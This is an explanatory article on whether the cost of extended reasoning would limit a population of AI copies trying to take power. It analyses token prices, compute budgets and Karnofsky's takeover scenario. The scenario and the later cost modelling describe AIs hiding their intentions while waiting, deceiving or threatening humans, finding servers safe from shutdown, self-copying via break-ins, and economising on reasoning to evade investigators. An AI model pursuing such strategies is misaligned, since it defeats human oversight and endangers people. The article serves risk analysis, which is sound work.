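# Whether dangerous AI strategies need expensive reasoning at every step or only at a few decisions

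## What reasoning costs and what the dispute is about

A reasoning model is a language model that its developers have trained to write out intermediate reasoning before it answers or acts. Longer reasoning lets it solve harder problems but makes each answer more expensive. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI disagree about how much this expense would limit a large population of AI systems that have goals their makers did not intend and work together to take power from people. Few systems could take part at once if every useful action needed long reasoning, but the expense might hardly limit them if long reasoning mattered only at a handful of decisions.

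### Tokens, effort and price

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. A model writes one token at a time and runs its calculations again for each one. Inference compute is the computation used to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. A reasoning model uses much of its inference compute on reasoning tokens, which the user never sees. According to OpenAI's developer guide, a response can use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens, which OpenAI charges for as output.

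In an example from a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, a model reasons for 3,000 tokens and returns a 300-token answer, and the user is billed for about 3,300 tokens. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and compares models, reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens. At that price, the response costs about 13 cents, compared with just over one cent for the answer without the reasoning.

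Developers can choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI's effort settings run from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them, and Anthropic's *Effort* describes five levels for its Claude models, from "low" to "max". The setting guides the model but doesn't fix a budget, so Claude at low effort still reasons about a hard enough problem, though for less time. On several Claude models, a developer can change the level mid-conversation. The same model can therefore give a quick response (an answer or action with little or no intermediate reasoning) to one message and use extended reasoning (a long, costly run of reasoning or search on a single decision) on the next. For coding and other autonomous work that lasts more than half an hour, Anthropic describes token budgets in the millions.

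The figures below, from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, show how the settings affected one model, since superseded, on the firm's composite test of knowledge, science and coding.

| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer begins | Output tokens for the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 43 | 3.1 | 3 | 10.3 million |
| medium | 52 | 6.6 | 6 | 18.2 million |
| high | 55 | 8.0 | 37 | 25.6 million |
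| xhigh | 55 | 9.4 | 97 | 32.3 million |
| max | 57 | 19.2 | 200 | 54.3 million |

The first step up in effort raises the score by nine points and uses less than twice the tokens. Going from high to max more than doubles the tokens and adds two points. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a cost of $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max, about a fourfold difference. The ratio can be much larger between problems than between settings. The philosopher Toby Ord gives the example of spending 1,000 times as much on a hard mathematics problem as on a simpler, more intuitive task (Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*). He adds that developers cannot tailor spending like this when they improve a model by making it bigger, because a bigger model costs more on every task.

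Using less reasoning per response can make the whole task cost more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which the player has to discover the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 17.5% at low effort for a total of $38,166, and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098. This is probably because a player who hasn't understood the game makes more moves, and every move costs money. In a second set-up, which preserved the model's earlier reasoning between moves, the model scored 98.0% at low effort and 98.6% at max effort, and the max-effort run again cost less.

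### How a stock of chips divides into copies

Long reasoning also occupies hardware. While a model writes, the chips must hold the model and a growing record of the text so far, and they read from both for every new token. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) examined a collection of 1.15 million reasoning problems in which 77% of the prompts were 50 to 150 tokens long and 45% of the responses exceeded 5,000. When prompts are short and responses are long, the bottleneck moves from calculation to the size and speed of the chips' memory, and each response occupies part of that memory until it ends.

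A copy is one running instance of a model. Many copies can run at once on the same weights, the numbers that training produced. Epoch AI, a research group, notes that developers commonly train a leading model on tens of thousands of graphics chips, while each copy needs only a few dozen to run. When training ends, those chips can run a great many copies.

The number of AI copies that can run at once depends on how many tokens each one uses. Suppose a stock of chips can generate 10 billion tokens a day, and a copy must take 1,000 steps a day to be useful, where a step is one message, command or choice. If a quick response of 100 tokens is enough for each step, a copy uses 100,000 tokens a day and the chips support 100,000 copies. If each step takes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, a copy uses 10 million tokens a day and the same chips support 1,000 copies. The owner could also keep all 100,000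 copies and run each at a hundredth of the pace. Ord points out that a hundredfold rise in inference compute per task either cuts the number of copies to 1% or slows them by the same factor, and that the total work done in a day falls equally in both cases.

The example leaves out the cost of reading, which matters for long jobs. In coding work done by AI agents (models that act through software tools over many steps), *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens, not output tokens, drive the cost. An agent must reread its instructions and the history of the job at every step. With a history of 100,000 tokens, GPT-6.2 Astra's discounted price for text it has already processed, $0.40 per million tokens, comes to 4 cents a step. A 100-token reply adds 0.4 cents, and 10,000 tokens of reasoning add 40 cents. A quick step late in a long plan therefore costs 4.4 cents, mostly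 for reading, and an extended step costs about 44 cents, which is about ten times as much instead of a hundred times.

Estimates for real hardware vary just as widely with the number of tokens a job takes. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* put OpenAI's output in 2025 at around 19 trillion tokens a day. If a working day of human thought equals 240,000 tokens, that output matches 80 million workers. But on a set of software tasks, the model of the time needed between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour. At that rate, the same output matches only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's final estimate was 7 million, with a range from 400,000 to 300 million, and it covered only tasks that the models could do at all.

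### Heavy-tailed cost

The compute used for reasoning is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few problems account for a large share of the total, so averages can be misleading. *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?* (2026) found that the longest 10% of responses used between 51% and 61% of all output tokens on three models, which were answering reading questions about passages supplied as images. By comparison, the tallest tenth of a crowd accounts for only slightly more than a tenth of its combined height. Responses that had already run longer also had more left to generate, on average. With another model, a response still unfinished after 256 tokens went on for another 1,200 on average, and one unfinished after 8,000 went on for another 3,500.

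*Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) offers a mechanism for very long responses. The mechanism assumes that a response has some chance of ending after each token, and that for some responses this chance stays tiny, for instance when the model is in the middle of a long piece of code that it has to complete. A modest share of such responses is enough to make each doubling of length divide the number of responses still running by a constant. If one response in 100 passes 10,000 tokens and the constant is two, one in 200 passes 20,000 and one in 400 passes 40,000. If the chance of ending were instead the same for every response, one in 10,000 would pass 20,000 tokens and one in 100 million would pass 40,000.

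A long response can result from chance as well as from a hard problem. In the reading test, when one response fell in the longest tenth, the next attempt at the same question did too between 43% and 58% of the time. If the question had no effect, this would happen 10% of the time. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* found that the most expensive runs on a coding problem cost twice as much as the cheapest runs on the same problem, which makes the bill difficult to predict.

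### Karnofsky's argument from numbers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky explained why the number of copies might matter. He asked who would win if AI systems tried together to overthrow humanity, setting aside whether they would ever want to. He argued that even AIs of roughly human ability would be dangerous, because there could be so many of them. Earlier writers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined an AI vastly more intelligent than any person.

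His calculation adapts figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. He supposes that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform) and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years of running time. Whoever trained the system could therefore use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. In his account, the number of copies could then grow, because they could earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

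The obvious weakness of such a population is that people could switch off its servers. Karnofsky describes how the AIs could overcome this in stages. They mostly behave well and wait while businesses put more and more of them to work. Some recruit human allies through deception, threats or sincere promises, and the allies rent servers and buy property for them. Once they have a site that is safe from shutdown, the AIs can make money, build equipment and develop weapons until they have a real chance of winning. He compares this to a revolution, in which the rebels mostly avoid isolated, doomed attacks. He also describes a variant in which a single AI breaks into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, and the population grows from there.

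Other writers have since made similar projections with different numbers. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that developers could use the resources that trained a model to run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed (Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*). AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading company will use 6% of its computing power to run about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed.

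All such figures depend on how much computation it takes to run one copy, which Karnofsky treats as constant. If human-level work took 100 times as much computation at every moment, the same 10^30 FLOP would run about three million copies for a year, a reduction that some writers find reassuring. The dispute is over whether dangerous strategies would need the extra computation at every step or only at a few decisions.

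### Routine steps and critical decisions

The dispute is about how many steps in a long plan need extended reasoning. A routine step is one that a quick response would handle well enough. A critical decision is a step where extended reasoning would change the choice and the change would matter to the outcome. The critical fraction, q, is the share of a plan's steps that are critical decisions. A plan with 10,000 steps and 50 critical decisions has a q of 0.005.

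In these terms, the question is whether a strategy for gaining power against human opposition consists mostly of routine steps. Karnofsky's sketch can support either answer. Working for an employer for months, renting a server and writing polite letters to a supplier look routine, and they would take up most of the time. But an AI population hiding its intentions from people who are watching for them may need to take care even with ordinary messages. No AI population has attempted such a plan, so we have no record from which to measure q. Its value also depends on the model, because a step that requires extended reasoning from one model may be routine for a better one.

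Difficulty and importance are separate properties of a step, though writers on both sides sometimes treat them as one. A step is difficult if a quick response is likely to get it wrong, and important if getting it wrong would seriously damage the plan. An intricate calculation whose result hardly affects anything is difficult but unimportant. Typing the right account number for a large payment is important but easy, so it needs a check rather than hours of thought. Choosing the moment to stop hiding is both difficult and important. Extended reasoning may not help even when a step has both properties. The whole plan could depend on whether a particular ally will turn informer, but if the available facts don't settle that question, more thinking won't either, and the step is not a critical decision under the definition above.

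Heavy-tailed token counts show that a few problems take very long reasoning, but not that a plan depends on those problems. OpenAI's effort settings also don't separate difficulty from importance. OpenAI recommends its "high" setting for both hard reasoning and high-value tasks, and within any setting its models use fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. Because that adjustment follows how hard a task appears, a decision that looks simple but has grave consequences would get a quick response unless something other than its apparent difficulty marked it as important.

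## The claim that costly reasoning limits a population of AI copies, and the replies

In December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, an early reasoning model. At its most expensive setting, o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle and scored 88% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that came before the ARC-AGI-3 games. Prices like this led some writers to doubt that the first highly capable AIs could run in large numbers.

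### Kidd's argument from the price of o3

In January 2025, Ryan Kidd of the AI safety research programme MATS responded to Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million AI copies. He argued that a takeover by force of numbers would be much less plausible if the first human-level AIs were as expensive to run as o3 at its top setting. He expected leading models to cost about 1,000 times more to deploy than earlier forecasts had assumed.

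He thought the danger remained despite the expense, but he became less worried about AIs that would win through numbers or speed, and slightly more worried about AIs that would win by thinking better than people do. He also thought expensive reasoning would make a stolen model less useful to a terrorist group, which could hardly afford to run it, though a wealthy state could.

The $3,000 figure is a weak guide to what an AI population would pay. It is the price of one puzzle at o3's top setting, but Kidd treats it as typical of everything the AIs would do. The puzzles also weren't very hard for people, since the average crowd worker got 75% of them right. One commenter on Kidd's post estimated that a person thinking aloud would need less than 0.1% as many tokens as o3 had used. If that is right, most of the money was spent on inefficient reasoning, which developers could hope to reduce. Kidd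 himself noted that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year.

### Greenblatt's estimate of 20,000 human equivalents

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a numerical estimate based on a similar idea. He supposed that when AIs first match top human experts at every kind of mental work, they will cost ten times as much as the experts. He estimated that a leading company could then use its computing budget to run enough AIs to replace roughly 20,000 experts.

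| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's spending on compute in 2024 | $5 billion ÷ 8,760 hours | $570,000 an hour |
| Spending three years later | $570,000 × 3 × 3 × 3 | $15 million an hour |
| Human experts this sum would pay | $15 million ÷ $300 an hour | 50,000 |
| AIs it would run at ten times the price | 50,000 ÷ 10 | 5,000 |
| Human equivalents, counting longer hours | 5,000 × 4 | 20,000 |

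Spending triples in the second line because the computing power of leading companies was growing four- to fivefold a year, while the computation that chips delivered for the same money was growing only about 1.5-fold a year. The last line presumably reflects that AIs can work day and night, since a full week of 168 hours is about four working weeks.

Greenblatt chose the factor of ten as an illustration, and the result depends on it. The same budget would support 200,000 human equivalents if AIs cost as much as human experts, and 20 million if they cost 1% as much. His standard is also stricter than Karnofsky's. An AI that matches the best human experts at everything is much more capable than one of roughly human ability, and this difference explains part of the gap between 20,000 and several hundred million.

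Greenblatt didn't expect the scarcity to last. GPT-4o mini was about as capable as GPT-4 some 18 months later at a hundredth of the price, a roughly twentyfold fall per year. He thought AI help with research could make future falls faster. At fiftyfold a year, 20,000 human equivalents would become a million after one year. When a commenter asked whether a shortage of only three months would change anything, Greenblatt agreed that it might be that short or shorter, but thought it would still matter. He also saw a further risk. Once expert-level AI became cheap, the money that used to pay for it could run substantially superhuman systems instead, so people could face abundant AI labour at the level of top experts together with a small amount of much better labour.

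### Few excellent workers or many adequate ones

Another commenter on Kidd's post pointed out that running many copies in parallel is one way to use inference compute. A hundred copies can try a hundred approaches to a problem and keep the best, much as one copy could explore the same approaches in a single long run. On this view, the owner of a stock of chips doesn't have to choose permanently between running many copies and running a few that reason for longer. The same chips can run many copies on separate tasks at one time and put them all on one problem at another. This works best when the AIs can recognise a good answer, because making more attempts doesn't solve the problem of choosing among them.

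A commenter on Greenblatt's estimate suggested comparing excellent workers at ten times the human price with adequate ones at a hundredth of it, and asking which tasks benefit from each. An owner could also employ both. If half of Greenblatt's $15 million an hour went to each kind, it would pay for 10,000 excellent human equivalents and 10 million adequate ones. For Karnofsky's scenario, this is very different from a population of 20,000 excellent workers, because renting property or keeping up ordinary business might need only adequate ones. The combination fails if the adequate workers can't tell when to ask for help, or if their ordinary mistakes reveal the plan.

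How much expensive reasoning limits AIs also depends on who pays for it. One commenter argued that a leading developer could switch its chips from research to running models and still have a large number of very fast AIs. Expensive reasoning would then mostly limit criminals and AIs that had escaped onto a few stolen servers, and would have less effect on AIs inside the company that built them or AIs that businesses were paying to run.

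A further objection came from the writer Gwern Branwen, who expected developers to use expensive reasoning mainly to train cheaper successors.

### Ord's argument for the limit and his exception to it

Ord notes that more inference compute per task leaves fewer copies, and he also considers whether the first copies' earnings could fund more. If human-level AI cost less than human labour, its owners could deploy it at a profit and spend the profit on more chips and more copies, which is the cycle Karnofsky describes. But in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord argues that each tenfold increase in inference compute could raise the cost of using such systems by up to ten times, so the first ones might cost more than the people they could replace. This would stall the cycle and give researchers time to study the systems, and governments time to see them demonstrated,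 before they changed society.

In the same essay, Ord raises a possibility that weakens the limit. A user might spend 100,000 times the normal amount on a few important tasks and get results that would otherwise need a new generation of model. If one task in a million received this treatment, the total bill would rise by only a tenth. Ord was writing about laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A model below the threshold could perform like one above it on the tasks that mattered. But an AI population could also spend this heavily on a few hard decisions.

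How well the option works depends on whether a model can make good use of so much reasoning. Ord notes that many methods reach a plateau beyond which more computation adds nothing. He cites o3 as a sign that the plateau was moving to higher levels of compute, because OpenAI had shown the model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

### Whether AI work was becoming more expensive

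By the end of 2025, AI agents could do much longer jobs, but they also cost more to run. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. In December 2025, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* used a METR chart to estimate the cost of having a model do an hour's worth of human work. He divided the cost at which a model reached a given time horizon by the length of that horizon.

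The agents cost between 40 cents and $40 an hour at their cheapest, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They became much more expensive near the limit of their ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 cost $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising as time horizons grew. He also warned that METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates, and that the true prices might be several times lower.

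Greenblatt answers this kind of worry in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Spending per task can rise because the tasks are larger, or because tasks of the same size need more compute. Suppose that a model spends $5 on a task that takes a person one hour, and its successor spends $40 on a task that takes a person eight hours. The total is eight times larger, but each hour of human work still costs $5 to replace. If the successor instead needed $40 for another one-hour task, AI labour would have become more expensive. Only this second kind of increase reduces the number of human equivalents that a budget can support. Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 was of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

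METR's data on individual runs mostly support him. At public token prices, successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share didn't rise as horizons grew from minutes to hours. The data also help explain Ord's high figures. The cost he read from the chart was a spending cap for every task, which had to be high enough for tasks much longer than the horizon he divided by. GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, whereas Ord's method implies a budget of over $10. The 3% figure is also biased, because it leaves out failed runs and models may succeed mainly on cheaper tasks. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, AI labour would cost less than a third as much as human labour, whereas Greenblatt's illustration had it costing ten times more than human labour.

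### How fast the price of a given ability falls

The price of doing something for the first time is also a poor guide to what it costs later. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Epoch AI's reply to Ord, gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That score took about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, with a newer model that reasoned more briefly. The newer model cost more per token, so the total cost fell only by a factor of three in those eight months. Epoch AI estimated that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, a job that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later.

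A more systematic estimate, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), came in September 2026. It found that the cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that in January 2025 o3, the model that had worried Kidd, cost about 30 cents a question to score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached about the same score for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, by the economist Tabarrok (2026), puts that fall at roughly 725-fold.

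If costs fell thirteenfold a year, a $3,000 puzzle would cost about $230 after one year and $18 after two. Greenblatt's 20,000 human equivalents would become 260,000 after one year and 3.4 million after two, even if the company's spending stayed the same. If spending also tripled each year, there would be about 780,000 after the first year. This growth is slower than the fiftyfold growth he considered, but the population would still be small by Karnofsky's standards for only a year or two. AI systems are already contributing to the fall in costs. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that serves its models, which cut serving costs by 20%.

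These rates come from benchmarks, which may overstate the ability of small, cheap models. Developers often train such models to imitate larger ones, and Epoch AI notes that models trained this way tend to do especially well on benchmarks and to be more brittle elsewhere. The rate also depends greatly on what one measures. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, tracked the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices fell by about half each year, much more slowly than Roodman's thirteenfold. The price per completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

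Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, while Zhu's index covers the wider market, so both results can be true. Like Roodman, an AI population could choose the cheapest model that was good enough for each job. But if it needed the newest model at a high effort setting for everything, its costs might hardly fall.

### What expert work costs in 2026

AI can now do some expert work for a few dollars. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got 98% of them right, at an average cost of under $3. At Greenblatt's rate of $300 an hour, an eight-hour day of expert work costs $2,400, which is 800 times $3. If all expert work were this cheap, his $15 million an hour would support about 160 million human equivalents, close to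 Karnofsky's range, instead of 20,000.

Not all reasoning takes this little compute. Chandra and colleagues chose problems with checkable answers that known techniques could solve. They point out that physicists also have to build theories and decide which questions to ask, and that AI agents had not yet produced a notable breakthrough in the field on their own. A person had already turned each question in *TheoPhysEval* into a definite calculation, whereas a population of AI copies trying to gain power would have to do that itself.

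Costs rise when the work is less well defined. *FrontierPhysics* (2026) tested agents on physics research from start to finish. Runs with GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort had a median cost of $15 and a mean of $27, and one run in 20 cost more than $91. These amounts are small next to an expert's wages, but they are the cost of an attempt, which may fail.

Spending more on the hardest problems often produces no solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gave models up to $300 and 72 hours for each of 68 unsolved conjectures. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them, and its other 66 attempts used the full $300 without producing a verified solution. It also disproved a third conjecture for $405, but this exceeded the limit and didn't count. The other four models resolved none. The price of solving such problems is hard to state in advance because nobody knows which of the 66 the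 model would have resolved with a larger budget.

Engineering work can show the same pattern. METR (2026) compared AI agents with people at speeding up the training of a small language model, a task on which programmers had long competed. Each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. People achieved more than the agents for the same money once the budget passed a threshold, which ranged from $0 to $3,000 depending on the agent's model. Experiments, not reasoning, made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the threshold has probably moved.

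Plateaus like these weaken part of each side's case. Kidd and Greenblatt assume that a developer could get top-level ability early by spending heavily, but on some problems no amount of spending was enough. The reply that a population could save its money for a few critical decisions has the same problem if those decisions are too hard for more reasoning to help.

Spending on AI labour is growing quickly. Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and that the 90th percentile was above $7,000. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the median at $2,400 a day by November, which equals Greenblatt's estimate for a top expert's eight-hour day. Emberson describes the same growth in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The price of a given ability was falling over this period, so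 the researchers were probably buying much more work, including work that earlier models couldn't do. OpenAI evidently thinks large amounts of AI labour are worth the current price. Karnofsky expects an AI population to grow this way at first, with businesses paying for it.

The population's potential size depends on which models it uses. Stewart's (2026) upper estimate, in *The Epoch Brief*, is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist, assuming they run on cheap models.

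## How much a plan saves by reasoning hard at only some steps

If an AI population used extended reasoning only at critical decisions, the saving would depend mainly on how many of its steps were critical. The examples below use invented figures to show how large the saving could be.

### The average cost of a step

Suppose that every step of a plan uses f units of compute, and that a fraction q of the steps also gets extended reasoning, which uses s more units. The average step then uses f + q·s. If every step got extended reasoning, the average would be f + s, so reasoning selectively reduces the plan's compute by a factor of (f + s) ÷ (f + q·s).

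This factor is always smaller than 1/q. Even if quick responses took no compute, the plan would still need a fraction q of the extended reasoning. If one step in ten is critical, selective reasoning can't reduce the plan's compute by more than a factor of ten.

With f at $0.01 and s at $100, the formula gives these results:

| Critical fraction (q) | Average cost of a step | Times cheaper than reasoning everywhere |
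|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100.01 | 1 |
| 10% | $10.01 | 10 |
| 1% | $1.01 | 99 |
| 0.1% | $0.11 | 909 |
| 0.01% | $0.02 | 5,000 |

When 1% of steps are critical, extended reasoning accounts for 99% of the cost. Making the quick responses free would save one cent per step, while halving the number of critical decisions would save 50 cents per step. Quick responses and extended reasoning cost the same in total only when 0.01% of steps are critical, or one in 10,000.

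The saving also can't exceed 1 + s/f, which matters when quick steps are expensive. In the earlier example of a step late in a long plan, f was 4.4 cents and s was 40 cents. With a q of 1%, reasoning selectively would make such steps about nine times cheaper, not 99 times. The formula also assumes that the AI identifies the critical decisions correctly. Every false alarm adds another s to the cost.

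### Human equivalents at mixed prices

Greenblatt's estimate of 20,000 human equivalents assumes AIs cost ten times as much as human experts for all their work. If only 10% of the work cost ten times a human wage and the rest cost 0.01 times, the average would be 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 1.01 wages, and the same budget would support roughly 200,000 human equivalents. It would support about 1.8 million with 1% of the work at the high price, and only 40,000 with half the work at that price. The other three totals extend Greenblatt's estimate and are not his own.

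The extension may count the same saving twice, because a cost of ten wages could already be an average over easy and hard work. For example, if 1% of the work cost 1,000 wages and the rest cost almost nothing, the average would be about ten. Such AIs would already be reasoning selectively, and the budget would still support only 20,000 of them.

The percentages here are shares of human working time, not of steps, so a decision that would take an expert a month counts for far more than a letter to a supplier. A plan in which 1% of the steps are critical could therefore need expensive reasoning for much more than 1% of its work.

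### When a few steps dominate the bill

The formula assumes that every critical decision takes the same amount of reasoning, s, but real amounts vary enormously. The Pareto distribution is a simple heavy-tailed model of this variation. The share of steps that take more than an amount c is (m/c)^a, where m is the smallest amount any step takes and a sets how quickly steps become rare as they take more reasoning. Each doubling of c divides the number of steps above it by 2^a.

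In a ranking of a plan's steps from most reasoning to least, the step a fraction x of the way down uses m·x^(−1/a) units of reasoning, where m is the amount the last step uses. When the index a is greater than 1, the top fraction x of steps therefore uses x^(1−1/a) of the total. The top 1% of steps uses about 22% of the total when a is 1.5, and about 66% when a is 1.1.

At an index of 1 or below, the average cost per step is infinite unless the planner caps spending on each step. With an index of 0.5 and a minimum cost of $0.01, a cap of $100 gives an average of about $2 and leaves one step in 100 unfinished. A cap of $1 million gives an average of about $200 and leaves one step in 10,000 unfinished.

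In *When Does Optical Context Compression Pay Off?*, the longest tenth of responses to reading questions used 51 to 61% of the tokens. If response lengths followed a Pareto distribution, that share would imply an index of about 1.3 to 1.4, and the longest 1% would use 26 to 37% of the tokens. This is only a rough fit, and reading questions are probably much more alike than the steps of a plan to gain power.

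On harder tasks, the compute could be spread over more steps. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, expects poor returns to extra compute in some fields where answers are easy to check. In one example, an eightfold increase in compute doubles the length of task a model can do. At that rate, a task that takes a person eight times as long would need 512 times as much compute.

Recent results in mathematics vary even more. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, published with a large release of new results in October 2026, puts the compute for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Binder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, estimates that nine problems AI solved cost an average of $110 each, and that the most expensive cost fifty times as much as the cheapest. He separately estimates $2.7 million for the Navier–Stokes problem, about 25,000 times that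 average. The problem asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. The work took 10,000 agents 88 hours, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026).

Binder calls his estimates highly uncertain because the companies publish little about the compute they use. The estimates also leave out failed attempts. Checking can add to the cost too. Translating a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, cost about $940 on average. A realistic value for s should therefore include the cost of checking the conclusion.

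A heavy tail helps an AI population in one way, because most steps cost far less than the average. But the plan's cost still includes any hard steps it can't avoid. A single step as hard as Navier–Stokes could cost more than everything else in the plan, since $2.7 million would buy 270 million quick responses at one cent each. Longer plans are also more likely to contain such a step. With a tail index of 1.1, about one step in 10,000 costs over 4,300 times the minimum, and one in a million costs over 280,000 times the minimum.

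### Planning around hard steps

A planner may be able to avoid a step that needs a lot of reasoning by finding another way to the same end. Suppose each step can be done in two ways, and the amounts of reasoning they need are independent and follow the same Pareto distribution, with minimum m and index a. The chance that both need more than c is (m/c)^(2a), so the amount needed by the easier way has an index of 2a. If a is 1.1, having a second way reduces the share of total reasoning that goes to the most demanding 1% of steps from 66% to 8%. A planner that doesn't know which way is easier can work on both at the same pace and stop when one succeeds, which takes twice as much reasoning as the easier way alone.

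Having alternatives saves much less reasoning when they share an obstacle. The AIs in Karnofsky's scenario could rent servers from many companies, but they eventually need a site that is safe from shutdown. Suppose every way of getting one requires deceiving the same investigators. Then if one way takes a lot of reasoning, the others will tend to as well.

The planner could also wait for reasoning to get cheaper. If costs fell thirteenfold a year, as Roodman estimated, a $1 million step would cost about $77,000 a year later, but people would have another year to discover the plan. The planner could instead hire a human expert for steps where AI reasoning costs more than a human wage, but the expert might report the request.

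AI companies doing mathematics have more freedom than a planner that needs one particular answer, because they can try many problems and announce the ones they solve. OpenAI set its agents to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, according to a company statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Binder counts 32 of the 100 most-studied open problems as resolved within six months. That rate is extraordinary, but 68 problems were still open, and a plan that depended on one particular answer could easily have needed one of those.

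The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, proved in November 2026, was the one very hard step on which a whole argument depended. The computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted to know whether quantum computers could answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer reads than ordinary computers. By 2009 they had most of an argument that quantum computers couldn't. Earlier researchers had shown that a quantum computer's chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial in the bits of the data. An ordinary computer could imitate the quantum computer by repeatedly reading the bit with the most influence on the polynomial, until the remaining bits hardly mattered. But the method needed a sufficiently influential bit to exist for as long as the answer remained uncertain. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that one always would, but couldn't prove it.

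Aaronson (2026) recalls in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that some researchers organised their whole research programmes around this missing step. Others found ways around it that gave weaker results. In August 2026, four researchers then at Stanford ruled out exponential speedups for quantum algorithms that read their data in a fixed number of parallel rounds, but the general result still needed the conjecture.

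PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the startup's research system, which ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof by the third day of a run. Lean accepted it, and the argument from 2009 supplied the rest. OpenAI's October release had not included the conjecture, and Aaronson wondered whether it was much harder than the problems OpenAI had solved.

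Three days is the delay, while the cost also depends on how many copies were running. Delay could limit even a plan with enough money. If a plan had 50 critical decisions that each took three days and depended on the one before, those decisions would take 150 days in total, however fast the other steps were.

### How long extra computation keeps helping

Spending more on computation for a critical decision is worthwhile only while it improves the choice. Experiments often show accuracy rising in proportion to the logarithm of compute, a pattern that *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives. Under this pattern, increasing spending from $1 to $10 improves accuracy as much as increasing it from $10 to $100.

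If every decision followed this pattern equally, the best way to divide a fixed budget would be in proportion to each decision's importance. The benefit of spending another dollar on a decision is proportional to its importance divided by the amount already spent on it, and the total benefit is greatest when this ratio is the same for every decision. A decision that mattered 1,000 times as much would therefore get 1,000 times the compute. The rule no longer holds once a decision reaches a plateau.

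The UK's AI Security Institute measured where some of these plateaus lie. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than testers normally allow and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Test | Increase in budget (tokens) | Average gain (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 to 10 million | 0.3 |
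| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million to 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million | 11.7 |
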